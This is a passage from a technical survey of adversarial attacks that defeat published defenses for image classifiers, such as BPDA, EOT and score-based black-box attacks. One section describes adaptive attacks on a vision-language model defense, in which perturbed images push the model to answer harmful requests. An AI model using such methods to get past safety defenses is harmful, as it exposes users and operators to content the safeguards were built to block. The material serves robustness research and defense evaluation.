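Using the identity on the forward pass makes the later layers compute their derivatives at the wrong inputs. If the layer after the rounding contains a unit that is active only for inputs below 0.55, a pixel of 0.60 is rounded to 0.50 in the deployed model, so the unit is active and the gradient passes through it. With the identity, the unit receives 0.60, is inactive, and contributes nothing to the gradient. The attacker also can't track the real loss, which in the example above changes only at the third step.

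The stand-in must slope in the same direction as the layer, at least on average. If the preprocessing inverted the image before rounding it, the identity would still give a derivative of 3 where the average slope is −3, and every step would lower the loss. The correct stand-in would be $1-x$. A stand-in can also have flat regions, where its gradient is zero even though a larger change to the input would alter the layer's output. In either case the attack fails without the model being any safer.

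### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ bits, in which bit $k$ is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behavior of neural networks, and the encoding was meant to break that linearity. Its designers wrote an attack for the discrete inputs. Against this attack, a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and one also trained on examples from the attack kept 80%.

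As a stand-in for the encoding, Athalye and colleagues used

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

and they state that $\tau$ is the floor of $\hat\tau$, that is, $\hat\tau$ rounded down. This can't be right. For $x=0.66$ and $k=3$ the stand-in is 0.36, which rounds down to 0, but the third bit is 1. No pixel value exceeds 1, so rounding down would in fact turn every bit of every pixel to 0. Rounding up gives 1 exactly when $x>k/l$, so the identity holds with the ceiling in place of the floor. The slip does no harm to the attack, which uses the real encoding forward and only the slope of $\hat\tau$ backward.

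That slope is 1 for the bits that are already on and 0 for the rest. For a pixel value of 0.66, the gradient therefore passes through the first six bits but not the seventh, which would flip if the pixel rose past 0.7. This approximation is rough, but it was good enough to reduce accuracy with the encoding alone to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than for an undefended network.

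When Athalye and colleagues repeated the designers' attack, the adversarially trained version kept its 80% accuracy, but under BPDA it kept only 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, without any encoding, kept 47% at the same budget. Adding the encoding therefore made adversarial training worse, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack. There was a sign of the problem in the designers' own results, where examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67% but an attack with full access cut it only to 80%.

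### Transforming the image first

Another of the nine papers proposed five ways to process an ImageNet photograph before classifying it. Three were familiar: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of bits per color (as in the rounding example), and JPEG compression. The fourth drops random pixels and fills the gaps to make the image smooth. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The strongest kept over 60% accuracy, and its designers thought the random choices were crucial because an attacker can't know them in advance.

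Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 60% and then broke each transformation separately. BPDA with the identity function was enough for bit reduction and JPEG, and EOT alone was enough for cropping. The last two transformations are both random and non-differentiable, so they needed EOT and BPDA together. The attacks moved every image into its target class and reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget the designers had considered. That budget allowed a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per value, or about 13 steps out of 255, which is not tiny. After corresponding with the designers, Athalye and colleagues conceded that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

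### A detector that fell without BPDA

The third case of shattered gradients was the detector. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how a point's neighbors fill the space around it. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbor in a batch of clean examples, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}$$

The value is large when the nearest neighbors are almost as far away as the $k$-th. The detector computes this value at each layer of the network and passes the results to a logistic regression. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had clearly higher values than normal images.

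Its designers had tried to evade it by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's objective, but the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the choice of neighbors. The gradient gives a direction relative to the current $k$ neighbors, but those neighbors change as the input moves, so the direction is a poor guide to where the LID would be lowest.

They ignored the detector instead of looking for a stand-in, and attacked the bare classifier, changing each example until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong class. Within a perturbation budget of 0.015, accuracy dropped to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of these examples as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The high values may therefore be a by-product of particular attacks, not a property of adversarial examples in general.

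### Binarized networks

Thermometer encoding and JPEG compression each add a single discrete step to an otherwise smooth network, while a binarized neural network has a discrete step in every hidden layer. Its weights are all +1 or −1, and each unit outputs one of two values depending on the sign of its input, so the network takes little compute to run on phones and other small devices. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this structure makes the usual gradient attacks less effective.

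The network's developers face the same problem when they train it, and solve it with a straight-through estimator. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard clipped form, in which the backward pass treats the derivative of the step as 1 if the unit's input lies between −1 and 1, and as 0 otherwise. An attacker who has the weights can use the same estimator for BPDA. Yet binarized networks often seemed robust, and *ARBiBench* (2023) lists studies that disagree about whether they are.

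*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) suggested two kinds of gradient masking, one from logits about four times larger than those of comparable networks, as in defensive distillation, and one from gradients that jump from one value to another. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) found strong evidence for vanishing gradients of the kind that large logits produce. They ran PGD with 20 random restarts on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16 network to 0%, but left the binarized version at 59.26%. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled the binarized network more often than examples made on the binarized network itself.

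Their repair is the one that worked against distillation: they rescale the logits before the softmax, here by a factor $\beta$. With $y$ for the correct label written as a vector, $p(\beta)$ for the resulting probabilities and $J$ for the derivatives of the logits, the gradient becomes

$$-\big(y-p(\beta)\big)^{\top}\beta J$$

If $\beta$ is too large, the first factor vanishes, and if it is close to zero, the whole product does. Gupta and Ajanthan choose a value in between, for example one that gives $\beta J$ an average singular value of 1, so that it neither shrinks nor stretches the signal much. PGD then succeeds almost every time. Since scaling the logits by a single number was enough, the step functions seem to have masked the gradient less than the logits did. A VGG-16 with binary weights but ordinary activations supports this, since it also kept 38.49% accuracy under PGD without the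 scaling.

The choice of stand-in can still matter a great deal. For small binarized networks, a solver can determine exactly which images have an adversarial example, so an attack's results can be compared with the true robust accuracy. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote each network as a logical formula and built a solver that decides most cases in a fraction of a second. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 with several stand-ins, and attacked each network with the stand-in used to train it.

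| Stand-in for the sign function | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped straight-through estimator | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Tanh with adjusted steepness | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| The same, also trained on examples from the solver | 26.41% | 22.55% |

With the clipped version, about half of the images on which PGD failed did have adversarial examples. Clipping sets the gradient to zero wherever a unit's input is above 1 or below -1, and training against such an attack rewards a network for blocking the gradient. The slope of tanh never reaches zero, and Jia and Rinard repeatedly adjusted its steepness during training to the value that made PGD strongest.

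Every row still shows a gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy, but ordinary networks have this gap too. In the results cited for comparison, a small ordinary network had 26.78% accuracy under PGD, but a verifier could confirm only 20.27%, with 2.47% undecided. The binarized networks in the table are also weak classifiers, with at most 39% accuracy on clean images.

Solvers can also carry out the attack itself. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) recasts the search for adversarial perturbations as minimizing a quadratic function of binary variables, and runs it on hardware made for such problems. The hardware found perturbations that fooled small digit classifiers even when its solutions were not optimal. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that adversarial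 examples exist and estimates how common they are.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks imitate the way nerve cells fire. Each neuron keeps a running total of incoming spikes, the membrane potential $u$, which leaks away over time. When $u$ reaches a threshold $V_{th}$, the neuron emits a spike and $u$ resets to zero. The output $s$ is 1 or 0, so its derivative with respect to $u$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. As with binarized networks, developers train with a smooth substitute for this derivative, which this field calls a surrogate gradient.

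The surrogate gradient isn't used when the network runs, so someone who obtains a finished network may not know which one its developers used. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains that most neurons get a gradient of zero if the surrogate's curve is too narrow, while the gradient no longer reflects how the loss changes if the curve is too wide. Even the original surrogate may not suit an attack, because the developers chose it for adjusting weights, not for changing inputs.

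The paper's solution is to fit the curve to the network under attack. Imagine nudging a neuron's potential at random and recording how often its output changes. If the nudges follow a normal distribution with the same spread $\sigma$ as the potentials observed in that layer, the average rate of change is a bell curve around the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-V_{th}-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

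Most neurons sit below the threshold, and the shift $b$, set to $0.5\sigma$, keeps them from dominating the gradient. For a neuron with a potential of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the derivative is about 0.26 if $\sigma$, the spread of potentials in its layer, is 0.5, but about one millionth if $\sigma$ is 0.1. The smaller value is reasonable because almost no change an attacker makes will cause that neuron to fire.

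With this stand-in, the attack succeeded on 100% of ImageNet images without access to the training surrogate. A second attack handles event-camera frames, whose pixels are either on or off. Each pixel can only be flipped, so the attack uses the gradient to select pixels where a flip should help, then tests the most promising by flipping them. It succeeded on 82% of one event-camera dataset while changing 0.24% of the pixels.

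*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore warns that evaluations that reuse the training surrogate can make a spiking network look safer than it is. It runs each attack with several surrogates and counts an image as successfully attacked if any of them works. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found obfuscated gradients in networks whose layers each learn from a local signal instead of one passed back through the whole network. Its attack combines a substitute model with BPDA by taking the gradient from a second network and using a surrogate gradient for that network's spikes.

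These results make a recent defense harder to evaluate. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an undefended spiking network kept only 5.92% accuracy under FGSM, and proposes keeping neurons away from the threshold and adding noise to their firing. This cut the number of neurons near the threshold by 40% and improved accuracy under attack. Some of that robustness is real, because a neuron far from the threshold is harder to flip. But surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold, so the same change also gives a gradient attack less signal, and the paper reports sparser gradients. Testing with one fixed surrogate can't separate the two effects. An attack that refits the surrogate to the defended network would be a better test.

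### Hard selection in a vision-language model

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a discrete step to protect much larger models. These are vision-language models, which convert an image into a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and process them together with text. An attacker can alter the image within a budget to make the model write what they want, such as an answer to a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues found that these attacks depend on a small share of the tokens. Their defense scores each image token by how strongly it affects the size of the model's last internal vector before the first output word, then sets the top 5% to zero. For harmful requests at a budget of 32/256, this reduced the attack's success rate from 82.73% to 0.91%.

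Picking the top 5% of tokens is a step function, because each token is either in or out. Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks that take the defense into account. One replaces the hard selection with a smooth sigmoid so the attacker can differentiate through it. The optimization was unstable, and the loss had not meaningfully decreased after 10,000 steps. They suggest that the gradient from the soft mask conflicts with the gradient of the attack's objective. The scores may add to the problem because they are themselves gradients, so differentiating them requires second derivatives of a very large network.

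The most successful attack keeps the hard selection. At every step it computes the scores, removes the top tokens as the deployed defense would, and follows the gradient through the remaining tokens. This amounts to BPDA with the current selection treated as fixed in the backward pass. In 1,000 steps it reached a success rate of 19.09% at a budget of 32/256 and 31.82% at 64/256. The third attack, which penalizes high scores among the tokens about to be removed, reached 4.55% and 26.36% at the same budgets.

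The defense still helps at both budgets, since without it the attacks succeeded 82.73% of the time at 32/256 and 68.18% at 64/256. But every image allowed at 32/256 is also allowed at 64/256, so the lower rate at the larger budget means the attacks missed some successes even on the undefended model. None of the three attacks uses the hard selection in the forward pass and a soft one only in the backward pass, the combination that worked against thermometer encoding.

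## 2018: attacking randomized and very deep defenses

Of the ICLR defenses in which Athalye and colleagues found obfuscated gradients, four did not rely on shattered gradients. Two of these made new random choices each time they classified an image, and the other two first ran the image through a very long computation.

### Why one random draw misleads

Suppose a defense applies a random transformation $t$ to each image before classifying it. The attacker can compute a gradient for one draw of $t$, but that gradient describes the loss for that draw only, and the deployed model will draw again. What the attacker wants to raise is the average loss over all the draws the defense might make. With $\ell(u)$ again for the classifier's loss on an input $u$, and $p_t$ for the probability of each transformation, this average is

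$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\ell(t(x)) = \sum_t p_t\,\ell(t(x))$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so if the probabilities $p_t$ do not depend on the image,

$$\nabla F(x) = \sum_t p_t\,\nabla_x\,\ell(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(t(x))$$

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so Expectation over Transformation (EOT) estimates it by drawing $k$ transformations at each step and averaging their gradients. If a single gradient typically misses the true average by $\sigma$, the mean of $k$ independent ones misses it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$.

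If a pixel's average gradient is 0.1 and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, one draw has the right sign only slightly more than half the time. The last column applies this to the earlier linear model, where each wrong sign cancels a right one.

| Draws averaged | Typical error | Chance of the right sign | Share of the full effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
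| 1 | 0.50 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 74% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% | 95% |

An attacker often needs only a few random draws per step, because an attack takes many small steps and their errors partly cancel.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) originally devised EOT, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, because adversarial images often stopped working when photographed from another angle or in other light. By averaging over random rotations, shifts, scales, brightness changes and noise, they made images that a classifier assigned to the chosen wrong class under 96.4% of random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image, so a randomized defense may provide some real robustness.

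Averaging over random draws can make a large difference, as it did against parametric noise injection, a later defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or outputs and learns the noise's strength in training. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, adversarially trained networks with and without this noise on 100 ImageNet classes, at a budget of 4/255. Noise in the weights raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 draws per step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The noisy network was more accurate on clean images (82.02% against 78.12%), perhaps because the noise had also weakened the attack used in training.

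### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resize each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and place it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. An image of width $r$ fits in $(332-r)^2$ positions, which gives

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

possible patterns. The defense needs no retraining, and an Inception v3 network with it still classified 97.3% of the images it had previously got right. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it took second place in the defense track of the NIPS 2017 contest, according to the organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

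In the strongest test, the attacker knew about the defense and optimized each image against 21 fixed patterns, made from five sizes and up to five positions. Xie and colleagues then classified the resulting images under new random patterns. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy. DeepFool is an iterative attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary.

| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 fixed patterns | Accuracy on fresh patterns |
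|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's 2-norm attack | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The two iterative attacks overfitted, finding changes that worked on nearly all of the 21 patterns but on far fewer of the others. DeepFool is also limited because it looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, which leaves no margin for a new pattern. The lowest figure, 32.8%, came from FGSM, whose single step is too crude to fit the patterns closely.

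EOT can attack the defense by Xie and colleagues using only a sample of its 12,528 patterns. The error of the averaged gradient depends on how many patterns the attacker draws, and hardly at all on how many exist. Drawing new patterns at each step also keeps the attack from fitting a fixed set. Xie and colleagues had considered an attack on all the patterns and dismissed it as "computationally impossible", adding that it might not even converge.

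Athalye and colleagues ran EOT at a budget of 0.031, slightly smaller than FGSM's 10/255, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. An image that fooled the network on 90% of patterns would pass this demanding test only 35% of the time. The attack still moved every image into its target class.

### Stochastic activation pruning

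Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. Their argument came from game theory, where a player whose opponent knows the strategy often does best to randomize. In stochastic activation pruning (SAP), each layer draws neurons at random, with replacement, and sets to zero every neuron it never draws. Neurons with larger outputs, or activations, are more likely to survive. If neuron $j$ has activation $h_j$ and the layer makes $r$ draws, the chance $q_j$ that the neuron survives is

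$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^{r}$$

The layer divides each surviving activation by $q_j$, its probability of surviving, which keeps its average unchanged. With 100 draws, a neuron with 1% of the layer's total activation survives 63% of the time, and one with 5% survives more than 99%.

The designers anticipated part of the attack. They averaged gradients over random draws before taking an FGSM step. They also plotted results for an iterative attack, which they said took much more computation and was noisier than on an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues wrote that the designers had tested only a single step. For their own attack, they first fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by values of $q_j$ close to zero, then averaged gradients over ten draws at each of many steps. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

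But the reimplementation they attacked left out a step of SAP, as Dhillon and Carlini (2020) report in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, a joint correction by a designer of the defense and one of its attackers. SAP averages its output over several forward passes. Without this averaging, the attackers had to double the number of draws per layer to match the published accuracy on clean images, about 83%. With 200 draws instead of 100, the neuron with a 1% share survives 87% of the time instead of 63%, so the reimplemented network was considerably less random.

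Dhillon and Carlini restored the prescribed number of draws and averaged the output over 100 passes. The original attack's targeted success rate was now below 50% at a perturbation bound of 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. Examples made on the same network without SAP and then transferred succeeded 70% of the time. This result suggested a new attack, an application of BPDA that runs SAP in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if no neurons had been dropped. It reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

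Why should the plain network's gradient work better than an average over the real one? The erratum attributes the difference partly to gradient masking, since SAP behaves much like the original network while making the optimization harder. Another possible reason is that SAP breaks the condition under which EOT's two averages are equal, because the chance of keeping a neuron depends on its activation and therefore on the image. If backpropagation treats the set of surviving neurons as fixed, it misses the effect of the image on that set. Consider a neuron that the layer draws $\lambda$ times on average. Its average output is $h_j$, so the derivative of that average with respect to $h_j$ is 1. But if the layer's total activation stays fixed and the software also differentiates the division by $q_j$, the gradients average to about

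$$1-\frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda}-1}$$

That is 0.42 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.05 for $\lambda=0.1$, and further draws do not correct it. Doubling the draws per layer, as the flawed version did, raises the two values to 0.69 and 0.10. Ignoring the pruning in the backward pass gives exactly 1.

The conclusion that SAP adds no robustness still held after the correction, but for more than two years it had been based on an attack that failed against the real defense. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both groups had released their code. They also warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse when applied carelessly.

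### PixelDefend

When a defense processes an image in a loop, backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 200 steps, the gradient shrinks to less than a billionth of its size if each step reduces it by 10%, and grows by a factor of almost 200 million if each step increases it by 10%.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) use such a loop for purification, which means processing an image before classification to remove any adversarial perturbation. They had found that adversarial examples tend to be improbable under PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each color value in an image from the values before it. PixelDefend goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 steps of the original, on a 0 to 255 scale. With the attack limited to changing each value by at most 8 steps, purification raised the accuracy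 of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack in their main tests. That attack did not take the purification into account.

They gave three reasons to expect that attacking the whole system would be hard. First, when they wrote the loop out as one differentiable network and attacked that, the gradients vanished. The attack took about ten hours on 100 images and returned them unchanged. Second, a standard gradient-based optimizer failed to find more probable images. Third, they had trained PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so a change that made an image more probable was less likely to also change its label. Only the third reason bears on whether adversarial examples exist, since the first two concern the difficulty of finding them.

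Athalye and colleagues purified the image in the forward pass and used BPDA in the backward pass to avoid differentiating the loop. This reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. Training the purifier and the classifier separately evidently did not rule out changes that survive purification and also fool the classifier.

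### Reparameterization and Defense-GAN

Another way around a loop is to search only among inputs that it leaves alone. Let $g$ be the loop and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ does not change, and writes the input as $x=h(z)$:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

With this technique, called reparameterization, the attacker avoids the loop and follows the gradient with respect to $z$ through $h$ and $f$ only. For example, suppose $g$ moves any point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1 in a thousand small steps. If $h(z)=(\cos z, \sin z)$, every candidate is already on the circle, so $g$ leaves it unchanged. However, the attacker can use only outputs of $h$, and one of them has to lie within the budget of the original image.

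Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed a defense that seems made for this attack. It uses the generator $G$ of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image $x$, the defense searches for the code that best reproduces it,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

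and classifies $G(z^*)$ instead. The search takes a fixed number of gradient steps from each of several random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues expected this loop to make white-box attacks difficult. When they differentiated through it, an attack with no limit on the size of the change fooled their weakest model on only 30% of handwritten digits. Yet without a limit, an attacker can simply submit a picture of a different digit, so the failure must lie in the search.

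Athalye and colleagues set $x'=G(z)$ and searched for a code whose image was close to the original but received the wrong label. They succeeded every time, in under a minute per image, with changes averaging 1.46 times the size needed against an undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN found the best code for every image, it would leave these examples unchanged and misclassify all of them. In practice its imperfect search returns a slightly different image, which was enough to defeat the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images and left 55% accuracy, which was the only partial result among the seven.

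BPDA may have missed adversarial examples for the remaining 55% because its gradient is approximate. The first attack shows that projecting images onto the generator's output does not protect the classifier, so any remaining protection came from errors in the projection. These errors act much like random noise, which suggests using EOT.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) did so in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They searched over latent codes as before, but added noise of a set length to each generated image and averaged over 100 draws, so that the wrong label would survive small errors in the projection:

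$$\max_z\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[L\Big(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2},\,y\Big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784}\le 0.0051$$

Here $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its length, and $L$ is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. Under the settings Athalye and colleagues used, with 20,000 projection steps, accuracy fell from 55% to 3%. With the original 200 steps, the projection varied more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried several noise levels for each image. Accuracy then fell to 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) credits this work with breaking Defense-GAN.

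The attack budget was large. The images have 784 pixels, so a distance of 0.0051 per pixel is a 2-norm of 4.0, while an average change of 1.45 was enough to fool the undefended classifier. Jalal and colleagues tested their own adversarially trained networks at 1.5 and 2.5. Defense-GAN may therefore offer some protection against smaller changes, but neither attack was tested at those sizes.

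## 2017–2020: attacks that use only output scores

An attacker who cannot differentiate a defended model can still attack it if it returns output scores. The attacker uses the scores to compute the loss, changes the input, and queries the model again to see whether the loss rose. These score-based attacks need neither the model's weights nor a differentiable substitute for a non-differentiable layer, so they work on both secret models and non-differentiable defenses. Their weakness is that they need many queries, although the number needed against undefended ImageNet classifiers fell from hundreds of thousands per image in 2017 to fewer than 200 on average in 2020.

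### Finite differences and ZOO

The simplest method estimates the slope for one input value at a time. Let $e_i$ be the change that raises input $i$ by 1 and leaves the rest alone. For a small step $h$,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

This two-sided difference takes two queries per input value. A one-sided difference compares the score of each changed input with the same $f(x)$, which takes about half as many queries, but its error shrinks in proportion to $h$ instead of $h^2$. The Inception v3 classifier takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three color channels, or 268,203 values, so estimating one gradient with two-sided differences takes 536,406 queries, and an iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

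Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made the method affordable. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. They started from Carlini and Wagner's 2-norm attack, whose loss uses logits, and replaced each logit with the logarithm of the corresponding probability. Nothing is lost in the exchange, because softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, and the sum cancels:

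$$\log F_i(x)-\log F_t(x) = z_i(x)-z_t(x)$$

The identity fails in practice if a probability is so small that the computer stores zero, as happens with defensive distillation.

At each iteration, ZOO picks 128 input values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for those values, and updates only them, so it never computes a full gradient. For large images, it searches for a 32-by-32-pixel perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 unknowns. If this search stalls, the attacker can switch to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels, and sample more often from regions where earlier updates made large changes.

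On CIFAR-10, ZOO produced the chosen wrong class in 96.8% of attempts, with an average 2-norm change of 0.40. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which ZOO adapts, succeeded in 100% of attempts with an average change of 0.38. When that attack was run on a substitute model, it transferred to the target in only 5.3% of attempts. ZOO does better than the substitute attack because it queries the target directly and doesn't rely on transfer.

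Against Inception v3, an untargeted attack with the coarse perturbation succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Each attack ran for at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, fewer than are needed to estimate one full gradient. The average change to the image was about three times as large as in the white-box attack. Targeted attacks needed far more queries. Chen and colleagues chose an image of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to make the network label it a grand piano. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed without the gradual increase in resolution.

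The step $h$ was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fortieth of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image. A change this small works on a network running on the attacker's own computer, but a service that accepts ordinary image files would usually round it away.

### Estimating the gradient from random directions

An attacker can also change every input value at once. Let $u$ contain one random number per input, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a small $\sigma$, comparing the losses at $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$ gives the slope along $u$. Multiplying that slope by $u$ turns it back into a direction:

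$$\frac{f(x+\sigma u)-f(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u \approx \big(u\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)\,u$$

The $i$-th entry on the right is the sum of $u_i u_j\,\partial f/\partial x_j$ over all inputs $j$. The product $u_iu_j$ averages 0 when $i$ and $j$ differ and 1 when they are the same, so the whole expression averages to the gradient. With $n$ random directions, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

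Pairing each direction $u$ with its opposite removes a large source of noise. An estimate from $f(x+\sigma u)\,u/\sigma$ alone also has the right average, but it contains the term $f(x)\,u/\sigma$, which carries no information about the slope and cancels when the estimates for $u$ and $-u$ are averaged. With a loss of 2 and a $\sigma$ of 0.001, that term is 2,000 times $u$.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, took this estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimizing without derivatives, and used the sign of the estimate in PGD. Uesato and colleagues used a closely related method from 1992, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), in which each entry of $u$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

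The estimates are very rough. If $n$ is much smaller than the number of inputs $d$, the cosine similarity between $\hat g$ and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. Ilyas and colleagues used 25 pairs per step, which for Inception v3 gives a similarity of about 0.01, so each step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The attack still makes progress because the errors of successive steps mostly cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up. With randomly chosen target classes and a perturbation budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, using a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

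They cite Clarifai, a commercial image classifier that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 and an attack with a million queries about $2,400.

### Why smoothing gets past a flat or erratic loss

For a larger $\sigma$, the estimator no longer approximates the gradient of $f$. It estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of $f$ over random points around $x$:

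$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\,f(x+\sigma u) = \int f(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

Here $\pi(\theta\mid x)$ is the normal density centered on $x$ with spread $\sigma$. In the integral, $x$ appears only in the density, so differentiating with respect to $x$ never requires a derivative of $f$:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \int f(\theta)\,\nabla_x\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(x+\sigma u)\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\Big]$$

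The second step uses $\nabla\log\pi = (\theta-x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$. Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, the paired estimate has exactly this average for any $\sigma$, even if $f$ is a step function. SPSA also smooths $f$, but over the corners of a small box instead of a bell curve.

With the earlier defense, which rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter, the loss is flat at 1.50 around $x=0.60$ and jumps to 2.25 at 0.625. An attacker could set $\sigma=0.05$ and draw four values of $u$.

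| $u$ | Loss at $x+\sigma u$ | Loss at $x-\sigma u$ | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 5.25 |
| −1.1 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

The average is about 3.4, so the attacker correctly increases the pixel's value. With many more draws, the estimate converges to 5.28, the slope of the smoothed loss.

The estimate depends heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.001, the value Ilyas and colleagues used on their undefended network, the threshold is 25 standard deviations away, so practically no draw crosses it and the estimate is zero. At 0.01 the smoothed slope is 1.31. At 0.25, the width of a full step, it is 3.00 if the staircase continues in both directions, the same value BPDA obtains by treating the rounding as the identity. Wide smoothing therefore recovers the average slope without knowledge of the layer, but it takes more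 queries.

Smoothing also removes small ripples. The function $3x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ rises steadily apart from ripples of height 0.01, but its derivative varies between −7 and 13. Averaging with $\sigma=0.01$ flattens the ripples almost entirely and leaves a slope of 3.

### SPSA against five defenses

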